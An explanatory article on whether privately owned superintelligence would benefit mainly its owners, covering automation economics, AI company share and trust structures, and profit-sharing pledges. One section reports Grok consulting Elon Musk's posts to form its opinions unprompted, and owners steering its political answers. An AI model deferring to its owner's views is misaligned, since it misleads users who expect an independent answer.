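# Who Would Benefit from Superintelligence Under Private Ownership?

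## What is the fear, and who has voiced it?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several privately owned companies are trying to. "Private" here means owned by people and firms rather than the state, so it includes companies listed on a stock exchange. One fear is that superintelligence could work exactly as its makers intend and still serve mainly the small group that owns it, leaving most people with less income, less bargaining power and worse jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom the press often calls a godfather of AI, told the Financial Times that he expects "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" as rich people use AI to replace workers (Fortune, 2025).

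The fear about private ownership assumes that AI will obey its owners, so it differs from the fear that AI will escape human control. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that people could lose control of machines that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In that case, the owners would lose along with everyone else. But if the machines obey, they serve whoever gives them orders, so researchers could solve the technical problem of making AI do what its operators want without settling who benefits. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) treats safety and the distribution of wealth and power as separate policy aims for this reason.

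Some people doubt that the distinction holds up in practice. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought reports their objections that most takeover attempts would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, and that it may not matter much which wins. These objections have less force for ordinary questions of pay and property, where nobody has to seize anything.

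The fear about private ownership differs from its nearest neighbour, the fear of a power grab, because it doesn't require a coup. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines such concentration as AI letting one actor or a small group gain enough power to disempower most people severely, in a way that becomes entrenched. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government; routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. These are one person's gut estimates, fed partly through a simple model. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* makes the same distinction, placing coups at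 one extreme and treating automation that shifts wealth towards the owners of capital as a milder case.

### The basic terms

A few economic terms recur in the argument.

- Full automation is the condition in which machines can do every economically useful task, so that production no longer needs human work. Some factories already run with the lights off because nobody works in them; under full automation hospitals and law firms could run that way too.
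- The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work. If a country earns 100 and 60 goes to wages, its labour share is 60 per cent.
- The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of assets. In the same country it is the 40 that people receive as profits, interest and rents.
- The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (all have the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If one household in ten receives half of all income and the other nine split the remainder evenly, it is 0.4.
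- Rent, as economists use the word, is income beyond what it takes to keep an asset or a firm in use, usually due to scarcity or market power. A farmer whose field happens to lie beside a growing city can charge builders far more than the field earns in crops, and the difference is rent.
- Compute is the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. A warehouse of processors that answers users' questions is one example.

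Either superintelligence or full automation could arrive without the other. If a superintelligence had no capable robots, people would still do the plumbing. Conversely, machines with only human-level ability could replace nearly all workers if they were cheap enough. The economic argument depends mostly on full or nearly full automation.

### The argument in four premises

People who don't own superintelligence could still gain from it through wages, assets of their own, cheaper goods, and payments or services from the state. The pessimistic argument has a separate premise ruling out each of these.

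1. Human work loses its value.
2. A small group owns AI and other capital, and goes on owning them.
3. Markets do not pass the gains on to everyone else.
4. Politics does not correct the result.

The argument needs all four premises, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it. In practice each premise may be partly true, and then the dispute is about how much of the benefit reaches everyone else.

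The claim about work is that once a machine does a job as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. Bostrom and colleagues picture cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, apart from work that customers want a human to do, such as making goods by hand. A shift from wages to income from capital would widen inequality if nothing else changed, because wages are more evenly spread. Hinton said at Georgetown University in November 2025 that companies are putting roughly a trillion dollars into data centres and chips, and Fortune quotes his view that they are "really betting on AI replacing a lot of workers". Such a bet is better evidence of what investors hope for than of what will happen. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), Milanovic, an economist who studies inequality, notes that AI may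 complement some kinds of labour while it replaces others.

Wealth is already concentrated, which supports the pessimists. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, cites the World Inequality Report 2026, which found that the richest 0.001 per cent hold three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity. In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, he also expects AI to concentrate wealth further. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that the three richest men own over $1 trillion between them, but also that global income inequality is falling. The fear depends, too, on the same narrow group staying on top. *AI dá všem luxus minulosti* ("AI will give everyone the luxury of the past"), a Czech opinion piece in Ekonom, gives a reason to expect this. It argues that new firms have usually displaced old ones because a gifted person had a better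 idea, but an owner of advanced AI can use last year's profits to buy more research capacity and reproduce a young founder's talent in bulk. Its example is OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model.

The premise about markets runs against ordinary experience, since cars, air tickets and mobile phones all began as luxuries and became cheap. Ekonom replies that goods become cheap only when somebody wants to sell them. A seaside hotel needs paying guests, whereas the owner of a nearly self-sufficient system of AI and robots would depend much less on other people's money or labour. Yet Ekonom begins the same piece by granting that basic goods would probably become cheaper and most people more comfortable, and objects instead to lasting exclusion from whatever is new and scarce. There are therefore two versions of the fear, one in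 which most people become poorer than they are now and another in which they become richer but fall ever further behind. Evidence that cheap goods reach everyone would refute the first version but not the second.

People can vote for taxes and transfers, so the argument needs a reason why they would not, or why it would not help. Lobbying by the owners is one possible reason. Bostrom and colleagues raise another, that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, discussed with Hadshar, elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material rewards. People are getting rich and do not object, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads. Redistributing money alone would not solve this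 version of the problem, because people already share in the income but not in the control.

### The claim about working conditions

The fear of worse jobs is a separate claim that does not depend on superintelligence. Employers can make jobs worse when workers have few alternatives and software can assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss them (algorithmic management). Both conditions exist today. The claim therefore concerns the present and the transition to full automation, which would end bad working conditions only by eliminating the jobs.

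Bargaining power links this fear to the larger argument. In 1964, the economist James Meade pointed out that people with property can live on it for a while and so can refuse an employer, whereas people without property have to earn continuously. If AI makes workers easier to replace, people without savings will be even less able to refuse.

### From Meade to Sanders

Meade advised the British Labour government of 1945–50 and later received a Nobel prize, according to openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*. Meade (1964), *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, sets out the problem for factory automation, and its reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI. A wage both shows employers how scarce labour is and gives workers their income. For labour to be used efficiently, the wage should match what one additional worker adds to output, which can be far below the average output per worker.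 In the extreme case, so many people want work that one more worker adds nothing, so the efficient wage is zero and the whole national income goes to the owners of land and capital. Meade had studied Mauritius, a sugar island with a fast-growing population, and he feared that automation could turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius".

He also supplied the arithmetic. Let *q* be the labour share, *p* the fraction of all property income that a rich group receives, and *l* its fraction of all earnings. The group's share of total income is then

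*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*.

Meade estimated that the 5 per cent of Britons with the highest incomes in 1959 received 66 per cent of property income (*p*) and 17 per cent of labour income (*l*). With a labour share (*q*) of 85 per cent, they received 24 per cent of all personal income. If automation lowered the labour share to 75 per cent, they would receive 29 per cent. At a labour share of zero, which Meade did not include in his table, they would receive 66 per cent, because all income would come from property. The calculation assumes that ownership does not change, and Meade warned that his figures left out education, which is also a kind of capital and was spreading to the poor.

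James Meade called the bad outcome the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a mass of people compete to be butlers and kitchen maids to a few immensely rich owners. He thought minimum wages would cost jobs, while taxes and benefits could even out incomes but would leave property, and the power that goes with it, in the same hands. He preferred to look at spreading private property widely, or at state ownership. O'Neill and White (2019), in *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust*, trace how his thinking led to a public holding of productive assets that could pay every citizen a dividend. Meade thought it "possible, though not certain" that automation would make the problem worse.

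Fifty years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had so little predictable effect on the present. His answer, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), was that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of them. Somebody with 1 per cent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 per cent of world output, because most output goes to wages. Governments tax that income, and when owners die, their heirs and managers want other things. Machine intelligence could remove each of these limits on fortunes. The holder of 1 per cent of the capital would also own about 1 per cent of the machines that do the work, could decide what those machines value, and could appoint a manager that never dies or changes its mind. Even redistribution might fade if machines gained votes.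 Christiano found this "plausible though very far from certain", and said he was predicting it, not recommending it. The essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* later made a related case about inequality.

Stephen Hawking, the physicist, brought the idea to a much larger public in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. In the answers, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he voiced both fears. He said a superintelligent machine whose goals differ from ours could harm us without malice, just as someone building a dam might flood an anthill. On unemployment, he said that everyone could live in luxurious leisure if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against sharing it. That fear depends almost entirely on politics, and he thought the trend so far pointed to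 the second outcome. SM2 Media reported that Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, dismissed him on Twitter as ignorant about finance.

In 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders gave the idea a different basis. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article for the New York Times, he argues that companies trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people had produced over generations. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". Sanders concludes that AI rests on a public resource, as Norway's oil wealth did, and that the public should own part of what comes of it. He later attached this claim to a bill. Unlike the four premises, his argument does not depend on a forecast. If it is sound,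 the public has a claim to a share even if wages never fall.

Sanders's argument is weakest where it moves from contribution to ownership. Every engineer and textbook writer draws on inherited knowledge, and few people think this entitles the public to half of their firms. Sanders can answer that AI companies copied whole works on a vast scale and now sell a substitute for the people who wrote them. That is a serious reason to pay those writers, but it does not settle how large a share the general public should have, or explain why the money should go to Americans when the knowledge belongs, in his own words, to "mankind". Bostrom and colleagues offer a reason that covers everyone. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of a catastrophe, so fairness would give her a share of the benefit if things go well.

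### Blaming the economic system

Some critics blame capitalism more than AI itself. Hinton followed his prediction about profits and unemployment with the words "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) develop a similar view in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of making a system act on human intentions. O'Neill and colleagues argue that firms racing for profit and growth will pass those aims on to the AI they build, so society has to align the economy first. They think human-level AI is more likely to produce mass inequality under capitalism, and more likely to produce abundance for all in a "post-growth" economy, which would put wellbeing ahead of rising output. In their view, redistributing income would not be enough, because differences in wealth are also differences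 in power.

Meade said much the same about power six decades earlier, but he drew a different lesson. He wanted to keep market wages, which steer labour to where it is useful, and to change who owns the machines. The claim by O'Neill and colleagues is also hard to test, because they reason from the incentives companies face and no post-growth economy with advanced AI exists for comparison. Ending private ownership would not by itself disperse control either. In nonplus's estimates, one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI.

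### Who disagrees

People who reject this fear do so for different reasons. Many economists, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, which destroyed some jobs and created others. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement popular in Silicon Valley, trust free markets and fast growth to solve global problems, and Andreessen's reply to Hawking was an early example of that attitude. More cautious optimists accept that work may lose its value but think abundance would make it easy to be generous. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year.

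Other critics dispute the premise. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. Some critics, including Wang, worry first about whether anyone, even the owners, will control these systems.

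## Who owns and controls the leading AI companies?

The argument about private ownership depends on who the owners are and what ownership lets them do. Three powers matter, and companies often give them to different people.

- The right to profits belongs to shareholders, who receive dividends or gain when the share price rises.
- Voting control is the power to choose the directors, who in turn appoint and dismiss the chief executive.
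- Power over the model means deciding how an AI system behaves and who may use it. Executives and senior staff usually exercise it, under the directors.

Voting control and power over the model are both control rights, and a shareholder can have a right to profits with almost no control. The table compares five American companies that build leading models. The entry for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on press accounts of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments. A company must file a Form S-1 before it sells shares to the American public. OpenAI's figures come from its October 2025 announcement, and those for Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, come from their 2025 statements to shareholders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

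| Company | Main owners | Special voting rights | Foundation or trust with power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In October 2025: Microsoft about 27%, the OpenAI Foundation about 26%, staff and other investors 47% | Only the Foundation appoints directors | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google (over $100 billion each), seven co-founders (roughly a tenth together), staff, other investors and, since November 2026, the public | One Class F share gives the co-founders 50.1% of general votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors |
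| Google (Alphabet) | Public shareholders, many of them through investment funds; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Class B shares carry ten votes each; the two founders have just over half of all votes | None |
| Meta | Public shareholders; founder Mark Zuckerberg with about 13% | Class B shares carry ten votes each; Zuckerberg has about 61% of all votes | None |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, with 38–45% by different estimates; other investors and, since June 2026, the public | Class B shares carry ten votes each; Musk has about 82% of all votes | None |

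### Selling shares without selling control

Founders keep control of these companies by issuing several classes of share with different voting rights. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 SpaceX had about 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten. The Class B shares are therefore 39 per cent of the company but carry 87 per cent of the votes. Musk owns roughly 45 per cent of SpaceX according to Lin, or 38 per cent according to Forbes. On either estimate, the other shareholders combined cannot outvote him.

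Public share sales in 2026 spread the right to profits a little further. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares taken up by the banks running the sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50. At the offer price, all the company's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*), so it sold only about 7 per cent of itself. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of the sale was set aside for individual savers. Ordinary people buying directly could therefore get at most about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic, though pension and index funds also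 bought shares on people's behalf.

Large technology companies got much more. Amazon and Google each had a stake in Anthropic worth over $100 billion at the offer price, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a separate sale. Google earns money from Anthropic as a shareholder and as a supplier of computing power, while also competing with its models. If Anthropic overtook Google, Google's shareholders would still collect part of the gain. Competition between AI companies may therefore spread profits less widely than the number of companies suggests.

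Amazon and Google hold their stakes in Anthropic as Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote. Anthropic created five classes of shares but offered only Class A for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each Class A share has one vote, but together they carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters.

Founders usually defend such arrangements as protection for long-term projects against investors who want quick profits. Anthropic applies this defence to safety. It warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But such arrangements equally protect founders who make bad decisions, since outside shareholders cannot replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to answer that objection by giving a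 separate body power over the board.

### OpenAI's move from capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to the investors. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

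The cap would have had little effect in ordinary times, because investments almost never return a hundredfold. It was meant for the feared case in which one company's AI earns trillions, most of which would then have gone to a charity.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the company's value depended on staff who could leave and on computing power that Microsoft supplied.

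In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter signed by former OpenAI employees, academics and others, including Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and in October it completed a revised restructuring.

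The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Other shareholders no longer have a cap on their returns. Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a market with many strong competitors.

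That exchange made the charity better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, because the charity now gets a quarter of profits starting with the first dollar. It made the charity worse off if profits go far beyond the cap, because the charity would have received nearly all profits above the cap and will now receive about a quarter plus whatever the warrant adds. Altman's reason is sound if competition lasts, but in that case the cap would rarely have applied and would have cost investors little. His argument is therefore a better explanation of why the cap was unnecessary than of why OpenAI had to remove it.

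The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. As a condition for not opposing the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. But mostly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this oversight. The attorney general required at least two members of the Foundation's board, including the head of the safety committee, to be independent of the company's board within a year.

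xAI went through a quieter change. It started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a similar legal form, and CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. At Google the question arose earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, had asked for years for a legal structure that would make them more independent, and that Google refused.

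### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders, most of whom came from OpenAI, started the company in 2021 and divided control between two bodies. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its single Class T share carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. To dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the trustees would first have to elect directors willing to do so.

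The other body is Founder LLC, a company whose members are the co-founders. It holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so a majority of four can decide. The Class F share carries no right to profits either. The founders' income comes from about 1.7 billion ordinary shares and options, roughly a tenth of the company.

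It is uncertain whether the Trust or the founders would win a serious dispute. The blogger thezvi concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which give them votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic had already acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company called this a safeguard in case the Trust worked badly, but it also means that the trustees are independent only as long as shareholders choose not to use this power. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that employees would decide such a dispute even without a formal vote.

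The founders' power over Anthropic can end, but no date is set. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The Trust would then be the strongest single body. The board would also split into three groups elected in different years, which would slow a hostile takeover. thezvi expects the founders to stay in charge until well after Anthropic anticipates transformative AI, so they would make the decisions that matter most for this fear.

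Even a fully independent Trust would protect the public only indirectly. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees chose their own successors. Nobody outside the company elects them, and they have no duty to pay the public anything. The arrangement moves some power from investors to a handful of people whom the founders consider suitable, and its value to everyone else depends on those people's judgement.

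### Who decides how a model behaves

Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic write the long documents that the companies publish on how their models should behave. Neither shareholders nor users vote on the contents. An owner's opinions can affect a model's behaviour through deliberate instructions or by accident.

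Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how an owner's opinions can influence a model by accident. Users noticed that when they asked its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts before it answered. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and Grok searched for what Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt. He guessed that Grok had learned in training that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning led from there to his opinions.

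xAI's explanation a few days later was nearly the same. It said that, when a user asked what the model thought, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions, and it therefore looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and it published the change. The response was quick and open, but the episode remains troubling because nobody had to order the model to defer to its owner.

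The New York Times found evidence of deliberate influence when it put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). Between May and July 2025, the answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right. In one case, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates. Users could trace these changes because Musk comments in public and xAI publishes its prompts. A company that quietly altered its training data would leave much less evidence, so the Grok case is good evidence that owners can steer a model but a weaker guide to how often they do.

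Deciding who may use a model, and for what, can matter as much as deciding what it says. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use. The company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose and declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. People who fear that governments could seize power with AI may see a private company protecting citizens from the state, while others may see unelected executives limiting what an elected government may do. A few executives made the decision, and a government with large contracts and legal powers could punish them for it. A company's control over its own model is therefore limited as long as the state is stronger than the company.

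### Promises to share the gains

Several people have proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most developed version. A company would sign a contract to give away a share of its profits that rises as they grow relative to world economic output. In the paper's illustration, the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

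Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion. A company with a profit of $150 billion, which would put it among the most profitable in history, would owe 1 per cent of the last $50 billion, or $500 million. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion from the lower band and $200 billion from the next, a total of just over 10 per cent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues count on the clause having a low expected cost for a company that doubts it will ever earn so much. If companies sign before anyone knows which of them will win, a good reputation with staff and governments may be worth more to each than that cost.

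None of the five companies in the table has announced signing such a clause, but courts could enforce it if one did. The proposal aims to benefit humanity broadly rather than one country, though it leaves open who would distribute the money. A company that signed might avoid paying by moving profits to another firm or spending them on growth. Profits can also differ greatly from what owners gain. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly from an accounting charge that arose as the company's own value rose. Anthropic would have owed nothing under a clause based on profits, even though its shareholders became much richer over that period.

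Anthropic's own plan uses shares instead. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the offer price, the 5 per cent is worth about $55 billion, or about $7 for each person in the world.

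The promised increases depend on terms that Anthropic has not publicly settled. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* lists the baseline, any ceiling and the method of calculating the steps among the missing details. If each step is 50 per cent above the last, a company that grew tenfold would pass five steps, and the fund could reach 15 per cent. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same growth would pass 18 steps, and the fund could reach 41 per cent. Either way, the board could add nothing, because the extra shares are at its discretion.

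The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than an independent charity. Anthropic says this lets it choose between grants to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. As of 21 October, it had named neither an overseer nor any recipients, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. An LLC also has to disclose less than a charitable foundation. The fund will hold non-voting Class N shares, thezvi reports, so even a much larger fund would give the public no say in the company.

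Anthropic says that it, its founders and its staff have dedicated roughly 20 per cent of its shares to public purposes. That includes the new fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and a programme in which the company matches employees' share pledges. About half of the employees take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Based on the founders' disclosed holdings, their pledge accounts for 8 to 10 of the 20 percentage points. So nearly half of the total depends on the seven co-founders keeping a personal promise, and on which causes they prefer.

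OpenAI makes its main contribution through the OpenAI Foundation, which said in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas such as curing diseases and the economic effects of AI. That is less than 1 per cent of the 2025 value of the Foundation's stake in the company. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund and reportedly offered the US government 5 per cent of the company.

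Musk replied to Anthropic's announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). The next day he promised every child in the United States a SpaceX share, and in November he raised the gift to two shares, one from the company and one from himself. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the value at about $18.35 billion if all 72 million American minors receive them. Lin estimates about $255 per child.

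The shares will go into Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as investment accounts for American children. SpaceX has limited its gift to active accounts but has not said how many qualify. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*, families can neither refuse the shares nor sell them for five years. SpaceX plans to hand over its half in December by issuing new shares, which reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5 per cent. Musk is due to give his half in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer his shares. He has said he will give another share every year, but neither he nor the company has explained how.

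The gift leaves less to the donor's later judgement than Anthropic's fund does, because each child will own the shares outright. But it amounts to only about 1 per cent of SpaceX and covers only American children, so people in other countries would get nothing, and adults who lose their jobs to AI would get nothing unless their children qualify. The children's shares carry one vote each, so all 140 million together would make up about 0.2 per cent of the votes, while Musk would keep roughly 82 per cent.

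## What happens to wages if machines can do all the work?

The pessimistic argument starts with human work losing its value, which could mean that wages fall or that the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, falls. If the incomes of machine owners grow faster than those of workers, the labour share falls even while wages rise. Economists have studied both outcomes, first for ordinary machines and more recently for machines that could do all the work.

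### How easily machines replace workers

Most machines make workers more valuable. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains this with hammers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, but hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is 2.

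The standard formula for output is

*Y*ʳ = *aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital, and σ is the elasticity. If competition makes firms pay each worker what the last worker adds to output, and pay for each machine what the last machine adds, the labour share is (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ/*Y*ʳ.

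Let *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, and let *a* be one third, so that workers receive two thirds of income. Suppose every worker then gets 100 times as much capital and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes 1/*Y* = (1/3)/100 + 2/3 = 0.67. Output rises to about 1.5, and the labour share is (2/3)/0.67, or 99.5 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, *r* is one half, so √*Y* = 10/3 + 2/3 = 4 and output is 16. The labour share is (2/3)/4, or about 17 per cent. The formula does not work at an elasticity of exactly 1, but as the elasticity approaches 1, the labour share approaches its original two thirds.

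| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 99.5% | 2.2 times | Falls to 2% of its old level |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 67% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 4 times | 40 times |

Workers earn more in all three cases. They earn almost twice as much with an elasticity of 2 as with one of 0.5, even though their share of income is far smaller. A falling labour share is therefore evidence that workers are falling behind the owners of capital, but not that they are getting poorer.

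### What past estimates show

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has long been above 1, so that accumulating capital raises the owners' share of income. Most of the evidence contradicts him. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and finds a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. At those values, the hundredfold increase in capital would raise the labour share to between 80 and 99.8 per cent.

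Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. After correcting for publication bias (some results are more likely to be published than others) and two methodological problems, they put the elasticity at 0.3. The two reviews give different numbers, but both find that capital and labour have been complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other enough to raise its share of income.

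Indirect evidence fits this too. Trammell and Patel note that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labour, which makes sense if a shortage of labour limits production.

All this evidence comes from economies in which machines needed people to build, run and repair them. If machines stop needing people, we can learn little from the past elasticity, and Trammell and Patel expect capital to become a true substitute for labour. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek similarly says that no economic law requires technology to create work, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

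### A machine that can do the same job

The formula above covers adding more machines, but not machines taking over new tasks. Suppose an insurance clerk earns $30 an hour, and software can process an hour's worth of the clerk's claims for $60 in computing, power and supervision. The insurer keeps the clerk. If the software's cost falls to $20, the insurer has no reason to pay the clerk more than $20 an hour for that work, however skilled the clerk is. The cost of running the software is therefore a ceiling on the wage for the job. If that cost halves every year from $60, the ceiling will be about $2 after five years and 6 cents after ten.

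A clerk does not have to accept 6 cents an hour while other work exists. If the next best job pays $25, the clerk loses $5 an hour, though the loss may grow as other displaced clerks apply for the same jobs and push down the pay. Full automation removes this option because the cost of a machine then caps the wage in every job, and the most a person can earn is the highest of these caps.

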